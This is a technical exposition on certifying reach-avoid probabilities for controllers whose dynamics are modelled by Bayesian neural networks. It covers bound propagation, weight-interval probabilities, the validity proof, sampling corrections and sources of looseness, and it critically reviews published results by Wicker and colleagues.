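Linear bound propagation (LBP) replaces the constant limits with linear functions of the inputs and weights. In the example with two hidden neurons, both limits are the function $x$, so the difference cancels and LBP returns exactly 0.

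A layer contains two operations that are not linear. The first is the activation function. Over a known interval, LBP encloses it between two straight lines, as it would in an ordinary network. The second is the product of a weight and an input, which is nonlinear only because the weights also vary. McCormick's inequalities deal with this product. Since $W\ge W^L$ and $z\ge z^L$, the product $(W-W^L)(z-z^L)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

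$$Wz\ \ge\ W^L z+W z^L-W^L z^L .$$

In the same way, $(W^U-W)(z-z^L)\ge0$ gives

$$Wz\ \le\ W^U z+W z^L-W^U z^L .$$

Both right-hand sides are linear in $W$ and $z$, so LBP can substitute the linear bounds from the previous layer and continue to the next. After the last layer, each output has bounds that are linear in the network's inputs and all its weights. Such a function reaches its minimum over a box when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and every other variable is at its upper limit.

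LBP is usually tighter than IBP, but not at every step. For the second term of the neuron above, the first inequality gives the lower limit $-0.3z-0.5W-0.15$. Its minimum over the box is −0.23, although the product never falls below −0.05. LBP therefore bounds the whole sum by $[-0.07,0.79]$, while IBP gives $[0.11,0.73]$. The linear limits make up for this looseness only when later layers combine neurons that depend on the same inputs. Since both sets of limits are valid, an implementation can keep the tighter one at each neuron.

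Wicker and colleagues compared the two methods on a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. It has four inputs describing the encounter, 512 hidden units and nine outputs, one for each possible advisory to the pilot. Two of the four properties required the network to recommend a fast descent, or a fast climb, throughout given regions of the input space. The other two required that it never do so in a given region.

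| Property | IBP bound | IBP time | LBP bound | LBP time | Weight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always descend | 0.9739 | 136 s | 0.9798 | 723 s | 10,500 |
| Always climb | 0.9701 | 117 s | 0.9867 | 628 s | 9,000 |
| Never descend | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s | 2,000 |
| Never climb | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s | 2,000 |

LBP took about five times as long as IBP and never gave a lower value. It reduced the uncertified probability for the climb advisory from 0.0299 to 0.0133 but made no improvement for the two easy properties. The network has only one hidden layer, which limits what LBP can gain. LBP gets slower relative to IBP as depth increases, because IBP's running time is proportional to the number of hidden layers and LBP's is proportional to the square of that number.

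### How much probability a weight interval holds

Many variational methods approximate the posterior by a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, which makes the weights independent. The probability of a weight interval is then a product with one factor per weight. If weight $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\Sigma_j$, and the interval runs from $l_j$ to $u_j$, the probability is

$$P(\hat H)=\prod_{j=1}^{n_w}\frac12\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sqrt{2\Sigma_j}}\right)-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sqrt{2\Sigma_j}}\right)\right],$$

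where $n_w$ is the number of weights. For other continuous posteriors, Wicker and colleagues estimate the integral numerically, usually by sampling.

A product of hundreds of factors is tiny unless each factor is very close to 1. For one weight, an interval of two standard deviations on each side of the mean contains 95.4 percent of the probability. The probability that all 554 of the puck's weights fall within such intervals is $0.9545^{554}$, or about $6\times10^{-12}$.

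The algorithm's intervals contain even less probability, because they are centred on posterior samples, which differ from the mean in every coordinate. The difference between two independent draws of a weight has twice the variance of one draw, so an interval needs about 1.4 times the margin to contain the same probability on average. For a margin of $c$ standard deviations, the average probability is $\operatorname{erf}(c/2)^{554}$.

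| Margin in standard deviations | Centred on the mean | Centred on a sample, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6\times10^{-12}$ | $7\times10^{-42}$ |
| 3 | 0.22 | $5\times10^{-9}$ |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |

Taking more samples does not make up for a narrow margin. At three standard deviations, covering 90 percent of the posterior would take at least 180 million intervals on average, even if none overlapped. Wicker and colleagues say in their 2023 paper on adversarial inputs that the number of samples must grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons. This estimate is too optimistic for a fixed margin, because the probability of each interval falls exponentially with the number of weights.

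The intervals therefore have to be wide, and wide intervals make the output box large. Each output of the puck's network is a weighted sum of 50 hidden activations. Suppose that all the activations are 0.5 and that each output weight has standard deviation $s$. With a margin of four standard deviations per weight, the IBP bounds extend $50\times0.5\times4s=100s$ on each side, because they cover the case where all 50 weights are off by the full margin in the same direction. The standard deviation of the sum is only $0.5\sqrt{50}\,s\approx3.5s$, so the box extends about 28 of the sum's standard deviations each way. If $s$ is 0.001, the box is 0.2 wide, or ten of the puck's position cells, even without counting uncertainty in the hidden layer's weights.

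The best margin balances these effects. Wicker and colleagues tested this in 2021 on a single step of a simulated car with 25 state and control dimensions. The lower bound rose with both the number of samples and the margin, but they warn that too large a margin makes the bound worse.

Some published bounds are hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. In the 2023 paper on adversarial inputs, Wicker and colleagues certified an aircraft advisory system of 40 BNNs, each with 125 hidden units and a diagonal Gaussian posterior. They report that they used five weight samples with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations and obtained lower bounds above 0.98 for 1.34 million of 1.8 million input regions. Each network has more than 1,000 weights, so five such intervals together hold less than 0.00002 of the posterior probability, even with the best possible placement. Either the intervals were much wider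 than stated, or the program did not compute the posterior probability of the intervals it had checked.

### Overlapping intervals

Wide intervals around samples from the same posterior nearly always overlap. Two intervals are disjoint only if their centres differ by more than twice the margin in at least one weight. For the puck's network, about 93 percent of pairs are disjoint at a margin of two standard deviations, but fewer than one pair in 100,000 is at four. When intervals overlap, adding up their probabilities counts the shared weight vectors more than once. For example, two intervals that each hold 0.6 of the posterior and share 0.5 cover 0.7 of it, but their probabilities add up to 1.2.

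The 2020 algorithm merges overlapping intervals "iteratively over each dimension". This is dangerous if it means replacing two intervals with the smallest box around them. With two weights, let the accepted intervals be the squares $[0,2]\times[0,2]$ and $[1,3]\times[1,3]$. The smallest box around them, $[0,3]\times[0,3]$, has area 9, but the squares cover only 7. The other two corners of the box are unchecked and may contain bad weight vectors. In ten dimensions, the two corresponding cubes fill only 3.5 percent of the box around them. For the advisory system just described, the smallest box around all five intervals would hold about a tenth of the posterior probability on average, thousands of times more than the intervals themselves, and almost all of it would be unchecked.

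If two intervals differ in the limits of only one weight, merging them adds no unchecked weight values. Otherwise, the program has to send the merged box through the network again and keep it only if it passes. Wicker and colleagues state as a theorem that the algorithm returns a certified lower bound. This holds only if one of these two conditions is met, but they don't mention checking merged boxes again.

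The reach-avoid algorithm requires disjoint intervals but doesn't include a method for producing them. Splitting overlapping intervals into disjoint pieces is always safe, because every piece lies inside an interval that has passed the check. But removing one interval from another can leave up to two pieces per weight, or 1,108 pieces for the puck's network, and each further overlap cuts the pieces again.

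The 2023 paper on adversarial inputs proposes Bonferroni's inequalities, which need only the probabilities of the intervals and their intersections. The intersection of two boxes is a box, so the product formula applies to it. The simplest lower bound is

$$P\Big(\bigcup_i \hat H_i\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_i P(\hat H_i)-\sum_{i<j}P(\hat H_i\cap\hat H_j).$$

The printed formula has its signs reversed. Even with the signs corrected, the bound becomes far too low when many intervals overlap heavily. Suppose that each interval has probability 0.6 and that all of them share a region of probability 0.5. The formula correctly gives 0.7 for two intervals, but it gives 0.3 for three, which actually cover 0.8, and −0.6 for four. Including intersections of more intervals at a time would help, but the number of intersections grows quickly. The program can also leave some intervals out, because a lower bound on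 the probability covered by a few intervals is also a lower bound for all of them together.

Another way to avoid overlaps is to start with one wide box around the posterior mean and split it wherever the check fails. A starting box that extends four standard deviations on either side of the mean in each weight holds 0.97 of the posterior. Wicker and colleagues mention such a branch-and-bound refinement and expect it to increase computing time sharply. With hundreds of weights to split, success would depend on finding the few that most affect the output.

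### When the posterior is a list of samples

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids most of these difficulties because it produces a finite list of weight vectors, which allows a margin of zero. The integral becomes a count of the networks that pass, as in the earlier example with 500 vectors. Distinct points cannot overlap, and a weight vector that occurs several times is counted each time.

The propagation is also tighter, because only the state and the control input vary. For the neuron in the earlier example, the width of the sum falls from 0.62 to 0.26. In the advisory system, Wicker and colleagues needed 0.073 seconds per bound with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.544 seconds with variational inference. They attribute the difference to the absence of overlaps.

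The main puck experiments of 2023 use such a list, so the shrinking probability of boxes in many dimensions does not affect them. It does affect the 2021 experiments, which all used Gaussian posteriors. The drawback of a list is that the certificate covers only the networks on it. A continuous posterior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of weight vectors, but checking 500 points guarantees nothing about the vectors between them.

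### Later one-step certifiers

In the version of their adversarial-input paper for a 2024 formal methods conference, Wicker and colleagues used IBP alone to obtain useful bounds for networks with four hidden layers and more than 16,000 input dimensions, so large inputs don't prevent certifying a single step. Other researchers have tried to tighten the bounds.

Wicker and colleagues report that the method in *Make sure you're unsure* (Berrada et al., 2021) gives tighter bounds than IBP and LBP, but requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. This might be acceptable for the puck, which has four, but hardly for the simulated car. The method also requires every weight to stay within finite limits. A list of samples meets this condition, but a Gaussian posterior does not, so the user has to cut off its tails. Multiplying the resulting bound by the probability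 that remains would give a valid bound for the original posterior, since certified values are never negative. For the puck's network, cutting at four standard deviations would lower the bound by about 3 percent at every time step.

BNN-DP, a method from 2023, uses dynamic programming over the network's layers, which is unrelated to the recursion over time. According to Wicker and colleagues, it gains precision by propagating bounds on neuron values instead of working with sets of weights. A reach-avoid step built this way would need no weight intervals and so would avoid the problems of margins and overlaps. But BNN-DP bounds the network's average prediction, which is not enough to determine where the puck lands. If half of the posterior's weight vectors send the puck to the left of the goal and half to the right, the average prediction may lie in the goal although no weight vector leads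 there. The recursion needs a lower bound on the average certified value at the next state. To provide this bound, BNN-DP would have to treat the certified values as a final layer, even though they jump at the borders between cells.

The method of Batten and colleagues (2024) fits the existing recursion more directly because it bounds probabilistic safety itself. Wicker and colleagues describe it as an application of mixed-integer linear programming, in which a solver optimises a linear function while some of the variables must be whole numbers. It could replace the one-step check and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. A more precise check would accept the wider weight intervals that a Gaussian posterior requires. But such programs can take exponential time to solve in the worst case, and the recursion would have to solve them for every cell at every time step.

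## Why is the result a valid lower bound, and what does it guarantee?

Whichever one-step check the algorithm uses, each certified value depends on those of the next time step, so a single overestimate can spread all the way back to time 0. In their Theorem 1, Wicker and colleagues prove that no overestimate arises. For every cell $q$ and time step $k$,

$$K_k(q)\le\inf_{x\in q}V_k(x).$$

The right-hand side is the lowest reach-avoid probability from any state in the cell. The short proof applies only to programs that follow certain rules when filling in the table of certified values.

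### The proof by induction

At the horizon, $K_N$ and $V_N$ are equal because both are 1 throughout a cell inside the goal and 0 throughout a cell in the safe set.

Now suppose that the inequality holds at step $k+1$ for every cell. At step $k$, a cell inside the goal has value 1 on both sides. For a state $x$ in a safe cell $q$, let $f^w$ stand for the network's output $f^w(x,\pi_k(x))$, $B$ for the noise box $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n$ and $\bar H_i$ for the certified weight set of band $i$. The exact recursion, written as an integral over weights and noise, is

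$$V_k(x)=\int\Big[\int V_{k+1}(f^w+\gamma)\,\mathcal N(\gamma\mid0,\sigma^2I)\,d\gamma\Big]p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw .$$

Five inequalities lead from here to the certified value:

$$\begin{aligned}
V_k(x)&\ge\int\Big[\int_B V_{k+1}(f^w+\gamma)\,\mathcal N(\gamma\mid0,\sigma^2I)\,d\gamma\Big]p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw\\
&\ge\eta^n\int\inf_{\gamma\in B}V_{k+1}(f^w+\gamma)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw\\
&\ge\eta^n\sum_i\int_{\bar H_i}\inf_{\gamma\in B}V_{k+1}(f^w+\gamma)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw\\
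&\ge\eta^n\sum_i\int_{\bar H_i}\inf_{\gamma\in B}K_{k+1}(z(f^w+\gamma))\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw\\
&\ge\eta^n\sum_i v_{i-1}\,P(\bar H_i)=K_k(q).
\end{aligned}$$

1. The first line drops all noise outside the box. $V_{k+1}$ is a probability and so never negative, which means that leaving out part of the integral cannot raise it.
2. The second line assumes the worst noise inside the box. The smallest value of $V_{k+1}$ does not depend on $\gamma$, so it moves out of the inner integral and leaves the probability of the box, $\eta^n$.
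3. The third line keeps only the certified weights. This again relies on $V_{k+1}$ being non-negative, and also on the sets $\bar H_i$ having no weight vectors in common.
4. The fourth line replaces $V_{k+1}$ by $K_{k+1}$, which is no larger by assumption.
5. The last line uses the one-step certificate. Every weight vector in $\bar H_i$ sends every state in $q$, with any noise in the box, to a cell whose certified value is at least $v_{i-1}$.

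The final expression does not contain $x$, so it bounds $V_k$ from below for every state in the cell. Repeating the argument for each earlier time step gives the result at time 0. The interval-by-interval form has the same proof, with the worst value $\kappa_j$ of each weight interval in place of $v_{i-1}$.

### What a program has to get right

The third inequality fails if a weight vector whose value falls exactly on a threshold is counted in both neighbouring bands. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and every next state lies in a cell with a value of exactly 0.8. Every weight vector then belongs to both the 0.5–0.8 and 0.8–1 bands, so the sum is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and the puck's "probability" of success is 1.25 even after the noise factor. Exact ties are common because Algorithm 1 takes its threshold from the certified values. They do no harm with only two bands, because the lower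 band adds nothing to the sum. Wicker and colleagues assume in the theorem that the sets for different bands do not overlap, and note that one can always enforce this. Excluding the upper endpoint from every band except the last is enough to do so. Overlapping weight intervals within one band cause the same double counting.

The fourth inequality has to hold at every possible next state, so states outside both $S$ and $G$ need the value 0. A program that instead uses the value of the nearest cell may give a positive value to a puck that has left the permitted region. The puck experiments could have this problem, because Wicker and colleagues clip velocities to the range from −0.5 to 0.1. Under the true dynamics, ten steps of full force in the negative direction take a puck from rest to a velocity of about −0.52, and further steps take it towards −1. If the program gives such a puck the value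 0, the bound holds for the original model. If it treats the puck as moving at −0.5, the bound holds for a model with a built-in speed limit, but not necessarily for the original one.

The induction also needs a correct base case, so only cells that lie wholly inside the goal may have the value 1. Suppose the one-dimensional example, with its goal $[0,1)$, had a cell $[0.5,1.5)$. A system in state 1.2 at the horizon has failed, but a value of 1 for this cell would count it as a success, and the error would spread to every cell that leads there. The program can safely treat such a cell as part of the safe set, with value 0 at the horizon and the usual sum at earlier steps. This is still a lower bound for the goal states in the cell, because their true value is 1 and no valid sum exceeds 1.

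### The index in Theorem 2

The last inequality holds only with the lower end of each band, $v_{i-1}$, so the $v_i$ in Theorem 2, on the choice of control inputs, must be a misprint. It is already in the 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues, and it remains in their 2024 version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, both in the theorem and in the formula below it for the best input.

The printed formula, taken literally, can also select the wrong input. Suppose there are two bands with a threshold of 0.5, and leave out the noise factor. Under input A, every weight vector sends the whole cell into an obstacle. All next states have value 0 and lie in the lower band, so the printed formula gives A a score of 0.5. Under input B, 40 percent of the posterior sends the whole cell to states in the upper band, while the other weight vectors lead to states on both sides of the threshold and count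 for neither band. B scores only 0.4, so the formula selects A even though A is certain to hit an obstacle. If each band is weighted by its lower end instead, A scores 0 and B scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so B is selected.

The slip probably arose because Wicker and colleagues number the bands in two ways. In their explanation of the recursion, band $i$ runs from $v_i$ to $v_{i+1}$, so $v_i is the lower end. In the formal definition, on which Theorem 2 relies, band $i$ runs from $v_{i-1}$ to $v_i$. The last formula in their proof of Theorem 1 contains the same slip, although the next sentence correctly names $v_{i-1}$ as the lower bound. The slip doesn't affect the algorithms, because Algorithm 1 multiplies by the lower end of the upper band and Algorithm 2 averages worst values without using bands.

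### Exact and estimated probabilities

The proof treats the posterior probability $P(\bar H_i)$ as known. For a Gaussian posterior with independent weights, the product formula gives it exactly, apart from rounding error. In double precision, the relative error is around $10^{-13}$ for a product of 554 factors. The limits of the output boxes also have rounding errors, so a strict implementation would round them outward.

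A Gaussian posterior with correlated weights has no such product formula, so the program usually has to estimate the probability from random samples. The estimate can be too high, so the result is a lower bound only with a certain confidence. This may affect the variational results in the journal paper, where Wicker and colleagues used stochastic weight averaging Gaussian (SWAG), which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during training. The usual form of SWAG includes correlations, though a simpler variant leaves them out. In their 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues distinguished their method from statistical ones, arguing that confidence bounds are not certified guarantees, but this distinction no longer holds when their own method depends on a sampled estimate.

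If the model draws its weights from a finite list of sampled networks, counting those that pass gives the exact probability. But if the list is used to approximate a continuous posterior, it may miss rare failures. Suppose that weight vectors with a total posterior probability of 0.001 send the puck into an obstacle from any safe state. A list of 500 independent draws has a 61 percent chance of containing none of them. Because the model redraws the weights at every step, a puck that needs 50 steps to reach the goal would hit an obstacle with probability 0.049, and a certificate computed from such a list would not account for this risk.

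### How large the sampling error can be

Hoeffding's inequality gives a correction that makes a sampled bound valid with high confidence. If $m$ independent draws of a quantity lie between 0 and 1, their average exceeds the true mean by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. The quantity here, for each cell and time step, is the worst certified value in the output box of a sampled network.

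Wicker and colleagues use 250 draws per candidate when they choose control inputs. Their policy table for the puck with one obstacle has 35 × 35 × 5 × 5 = 30,625 cells, and with a horizon of 50 steps there are 1,531,250 averages to estimate. The union bound says that the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the individual error probabilities. To keep the total at 0.01, each average may fail with probability $0.01/1{,}531{,}250$, or about $6.5\times10^{-9}$. This requires a correction of

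$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1{,}531{,}250/0.01)}{2\times250}}\approx0.194 .$$

The program has to subtract 0.194 from every average before multiplying by $\eta^n$. Even if every sampled network sends the cell to the best cells available, the certified value is 0.77 one step from the goal, 0.56 at two steps, 0.35 at three, 0.15 at four and 0 at five, so the corrected bound is useless for a horizon of 50.

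The calculation also relies on assumptions that a program could easily break:

- The draws must be independent. Successive samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are usually correlated, so 250 of them carry less information than 250 independent draws.
- Each time step needs fresh draws. The certified values at step $k+1$ depend on the draws made there, and reusing those draws at step $k$ would make the quantity being averaged depend on its own sample. Different cells at the same time step may share draws.
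- The choice of policy must not depend on the draws used to certify it. Picking the best of 100 control inputs by their sample averages favours inputs that happened to get lucky draws. Extending the union bound to all 100 candidates raises the correction to 0.217.

Certifying fewer cells would reduce the correction only slightly, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. Even for a single cell at a single time step, the correction is 0.096. More draws reduce it slowly, and a correction of 0.01 takes about 94,000 draws per cell and time step. Scaling the correction by the highest certified value at the next step improves the bound with less computation, and is valid because no draw can exceed that value. In the favourable case above, each step then multiplies the value by 0.77, which leaves 0.28 after five steps and 0.08 after ten.

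Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when nearly all sampled networks succeed, because it allows for the largest possible variance. If all 250 pass a pass-or-fail test, the binomial distribution gives a lower limit of 0.927 at the same error level, a correction of only 0.073. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) used this effect to test image classifiers. They drew networks from the posterior, ran a verifier for ordinary networks on each, and stopped once they had enough draws for the required accuracy. Their sample-size formula, due to Massart, depends on how close the pass rate is to 0 or 1. To estimate the pass rate to within 0.01 at the confidence level needed here, the general formula they compare it with requires about 98,000 draws. Massart's requires about 5,400 if a confidence interval has already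 placed the pass rate above 0.99 and the allowed error probability is split equally between the interval and the estimate.

A program can also save draws by concentrating them on the difficult cells. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, use confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the program checks them. An ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee if the program checks it repeatedly and uses the results to decide when to stop. On an image-classification task, their method averaged 49 draws per input and agreed with a 1,000-sample reference on 99.8 percent of inputs. Using the same number of draws for every input took 136 per input to match this. They also give a stopping rule for deciding whether a probability reaches a required level. In a reach-avoid problem, this rule could settle the clear cases early, but their error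 level of 0.05 applies to one input at a time, so certifying a whole table would require a much stricter level.

When the posterior is a list of 500 networks, none of this is necessary. Testing all 500 takes only twice as long as testing 250 and removes the need for the correction.

### What the certified number means

If $K_0(q)=0.8$, the model reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.8 from every starting state in $q$. This guarantee holds for one trained posterior, Gaussian noise with the stated variance, and a policy that observes the exact state. It does not cover a policy that acts on noisy sensor readings. The value 0.8 does not mean that 80 percent of the starting states are safe, or that an engineer can be 80 percent confident in the real machine.

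The real system's success rate can be far lower than the certified bound. In the one-dimensional example, the bound for reaching the goal from $[2,3)$ within two steps is 0.918. Suppose the real system multiplies its state by 0.6 at each step, while the posterior puts the factor near 0.4. Without noise, a system that starts at 2.9 moves to 1.74 and then to 1.044, just outside the goal. With noise, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time. The proof is still correct because it bounds the success probability under the posterior, which is wrong about this system.

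Wicker and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the supplement to their 2021 paper. They consider it reasonable to verify a policy against one's posterior beliefs, but warn that flawed beliefs, such as those from too crude an approximation of the posterior, can leave "a gap between posterior belief and reality". If the approximation understates uncertainty, it gives less probability to weight vectors that fail, which can raise the certified value without making the machine safer.

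### What a claim about the real machine would require

To extend the bound to the machine, an engineer would have to show how far the model can be from it. Suppose that the machine's next state also depends only on its current state and control input, and that for every safe state and every set of next states, the model's probability of landing in the set is within $\delta$ of the machine's. Replacing the model with the machine then changes the expected value of $V_{k+1}$ by at most $\delta$, because $V_{k+1}$ lies between 0 and 1. Over $N$ steps these changes total at most $N\delta$, so $K_0(q)-N\delta$ is a lower bound on the machine's reach-avoid probability.

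This condition is very strict. To lose no more than 0.05 over 50 steps, $\delta$ can be at most 0.001. If the model and the machine both had Gaussian noise with the same variance, their means could differ by only about 0.0025 standard deviations of that noise. A posterior with any appreciable spread would not meet the condition.

A limit on the prediction error in each state dimension is easier to use. If one network always predicts the machine's next state, apart from noise, to within $e$, the algorithm can use this network alone, without the posterior, and widen its output box by $e$ on every side. The proof then applies to the machine, provided the noise model is right. The difficulty is finding $e$, because recorded transitions cannot establish it without an assumption about how quickly the dynamics change between the recorded states.

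The calculation redraws the network from the posterior at every step, but the machine's law of motion stays the same, so an engineer who trusts the posterior and wants a probability averaged over it needs a further correction. Running a separate recursion for each sampled network provides it. This takes about as many passes through the networks as the original calculation, which also tests every network in every cell, but it requires a separate table of values for each network.

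Trials on the machine avoid these assumptions. If 300 independent trials all succeed, the success rate is at least 0.985 with 99 percent confidence, for starting states chosen the same way as in the trials. This requires no BNN, but it does require running the machine 300 times under a policy that might damage it.

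## Where does the bound lose probability?

A valid lower bound can still be too low to be useful. Suppose the puck needs 50 steps to reach the goal from a certain cell and almost always succeeds. With the noise level that Wicker and colleagues chose in 2023, the certified value of this cell cannot exceed 0.134, because the inequalities in the proof lose a little probability at every step.

### Discarded noise

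The method counts all noise outside the noise box as failure, so each step multiplies the certified value by $\eta^n$. A cell outside the goal can therefore have a value of at most $\eta^n$, even if every network in the posterior sends it straight into the goal. If every output box from a cell touches some cell outside the goal, the puck needs a second step, and the value is at most $\eta^{2n}$. By the same reasoning, the value of a cell at least $k$ steps from the goal is at most $\eta^{nk}$. For the puck, with its four state dimensions, this gives the following ceilings:

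| Noise level $\eta$ | Reach of the noise box | 1 step | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.58σ | 0.961 | 0.669 | 0.366 | 0.134 |
| 0.999 | 3.29σ | 0.996 | 0.961 | 0.905 | 0.819 |
| 0.9999 | 3.89σ | 0.9996 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

The ceiling depends on the distance to the goal, not on the horizon. For a cell five steps from the goal, the ceiling includes five steps of loss even if the horizon is 50. The ceiling doesn't depend on $\sigma$ either, so noise that barely moves the puck lowers the ceiling as much as noise that moves it across several cells.

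Some published bounds are above this ceiling. Wicker and colleagues reported in 2021 that bounds for the puck without obstacles were "close to 1" at what they call an order of magnitude of time steps from the goal. If that means about ten steps, the ceiling is 0.669. Their hovercraft has five state dimensions, which gives a one-step ceiling of 0.951, but its average certified value with improved control inputs is 0.9706. An average that high is possible only if at least 40 percent of the starting cells already lie in the goal.

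The 2023 results have the same problem. For the layout with one obstacle and optimised control inputs, Wicker and colleagues give an average of 0.789 over all cells, but only 80.8 percent of the cells have a value above zero. Those cells must average 0.976, which is more than the one-step ceiling of 0.961. Either the programs used a noise level closer to 1 than the stated 0.99, or they left out the factor $\eta^n$. Without the factor, the numbers are lower bounds for a model whose noise never leaves the noise box, but not necessarily for the Gaussian model.

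### Choosing the noise level

Increasing $\eta$ raises the ceiling but widens the noise box, which may then touch cells with lower values. The box grows slowly because Gaussian tails decay quickly. For a ceiling of 0.95 after 50 steps, the box must extend to 3.66σ instead of 2.58σ.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how $\sigma$ compares with the cell width, which is 0.02 for the puck's position. If $\sigma$ is 0.005, going from 0.99 to 0.999 moves each side of the box by less than a fifth of a cell. If $\sigma$ is 0.05, it moves each side by nearly two cells, which matters next to an obstacle.

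A higher noise level can also lower the bound. In the one-dimensional example, raising $\eta$ from 0.99 to 0.999 widens the noise limit from 0.05 to 0.064. Fewer weights then keep all next states inside the goal, and the one-step value of the cell $[1,2)$ falls from 0.924 to 0.912. Over a long route, the higher level would usually give a larger bound, because the loss from discarded noise recurs at every step.

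The proof works for any $\eta$, and $\eta$ may differ between cells, time steps and even weight intervals. The network's output limits do not depend on $\eta$, so the program can compute them once, try several noise boxes and keep the best result.

### Weights that no accepted interval covers

A weight vector outside every accepted interval adds nothing to the bound, just like one that steers the puck into an obstacle. This loss is hard to avoid with a Gaussian posterior, because even wide intervals leave out some of the probability. For the puck's network, an interval of four standard deviations on each side of the mean contains 0.97 of the posterior probability. Even if that interval passed the check in every cell, the uncovered weights alone would reduce the bound to about 0.70 after ten steps and 0.17 after 50.

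With a finite list of networks, the program can cover all the probability only if it tests every network. Algorithm 1 draws networks at random with replacement. If the list has 500 equally likely networks, 500 draws miss about 184 of them on average, so the certified value is about 0.63 at best. Testing each network once, in order, would also take 500 tests and would miss none.

The one-step car test of 2021 shows this loss without any build-up over time. In it, Wicker and colleagues raised the bound by using more samples and wider margins. They counted an action as safe if it did not move the car away from the goal at the next step. The car's network has 23 state inputs, two control inputs and 128 hidden units, or about 6,300 weights and biases. At a margin of four standard deviations, an interval centred on a posterior sample holds about $10^{-13}$ of the posterior on average, so no realistic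 number of samples would help. At five it holds 0.08, and at six 0.87. Extra samples therefore help much only at margins close to five standard deviations. At wider margins, a single interval covers most of the posterior, but its output box may be too large to pass the safety check.

More samples cannot raise the car's bound above the noise ceiling, which is $0.99^{23}\approx0.794$ for one step. Much of this loss is unnecessary because the distance to the goal depends only on the car's position. Noise in the other state dimensions cannot affect the outcome of a single step, so the program could leave that noise unrestricted.

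A single fixed margin also doesn't suit every cell, because a wide interval may pass the check in open space while only a narrow one will pass beside an obstacle. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) start with a small interval around a sampled weight vector, enlarge it in equal steps until the check fails, and keep the last interval that passed. With the same samples and starting margin, the resulting intervals always cover at least as much as fixed ones. A second version of the algorithm uses the gradient of the network's output to extend the interval further for weights that are less likely to cause a failure. On image classifiers, their bounds were up to 40 percent tighter than those of the fixed-margin method.

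The first version would fit into Algorithm 1 unchanged but would need several checks per sample. The second assumes that a single linear boundary separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, which is rarely true when cells have different values. If the program credits each interval separately, it has no pass-or-fail test for when to stop, so it should keep the size with the highest product of posterior probability and worst value $\kappa_j$.

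### Output boxes that are too large

A weight interval gets the lowest certified value that its output box touches. If one corner of the box overlaps an obstacle, the whole interval gets a value of zero, even if no combination of state, weight vector and noise value in the allowed ranges could take the puck there.

Boxes become too large partly because interval bound propagation (IBP) does not track how neurons depend on each other, and this error grows from layer to layer. Consider two linear layers that each turn the inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ into $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. The second layer undoes the first, so inputs between −1 and 1 come back unchanged, but IBP widens the range by a factor of $\sqrt2$ in each layer and returns −2 to 2. Ten such layers would also return their inputs unchanged, but IBP would widen the range 32-fold. Linear bound propagation is exact on this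 example, but its bounds on curved activation functions and on products of weights and inputs also loosen with depth. Consistent with this, Wicker and colleagues obtained smaller lower bounds for deeper networks in their 2023 experiments.

Wide weight intervals make this worse. However, the backward recursion starts each step from a single cell, not from the previous output box, so the box does not keep growing and only the lost probability carries over from one time step to the next.

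### Rounding down to a value band

With fixed value bands, the recursion rounds each next-step value down to the lower end of its band. Suppose there are ten bands of width 0.1, and the puck always moves one step closer to the goal. A cell next to the goal leads to states of value 1, which the recursion rounds down to 0.9. Multiplying by the noise factor gives the cell a value of 0.865. For the next cell back, this value is rounded down to 0.8, and the noise factor reduces it to 0.769. The value drops one band with each further step back and reaches 0 at the tenth cell, although the noise ceiling there is 0.669.

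Algorithm 1 avoids most of this by adapting its threshold to each cell, and crediting each interval separately removes the rounding loss altogether.

### How the losses multiply

Suppose each step retains 95 percent of the next cell's certified value after all these losses. The bound falls to 0.60 after 10 steps and 0.08 after 50. For a bound of 0.9 after 50 steps, each step would have to retain 99.8 percent.

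The true probability need not fall in this way. If an unusually large disturbance pushes the puck off course, the policy can usually correct for it at the next step, but the bound excludes such recoveries when the disturbance lies outside the noise box. The recursion also counts a trajectory as a failure as soon as the model draws an uncovered weight, wherever that weight would have sent the puck. A policy that corrects errors well can therefore have a high probability of success and a very low certified value.

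### Zeros behind the obstacle

In one of the 2021 tasks, an obstacle lay between the puck and the goal. Simulated trajectories went around it and reached the goal, but the cells directly behind the obstacle had a certified value of 0. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to the conservatism of a lower bound and do not identify a particular source of the loss.

The route around the obstacle takes more steps, which lowers the bound, but repeatedly multiplying by 0.961 never gives exactly 0. Under Algorithm 1, a cell with some positive value nearby gets 0 only if no weight interval passes the threshold, and several things make this likely behind an obstacle.

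The puck has to pass close to the obstacle's edge, where even a slightly oversized output box can touch the obstacle. The policy also has to send the puck left from some states and right from others, and a cell on the dividing line contains both kinds of state. The box of possible control inputs for that cell then includes everything in between, such as pushing straight ahead, even if the policy never does this from any state in the cell. This problem does not arise in a simulation, which follows one state with one input.

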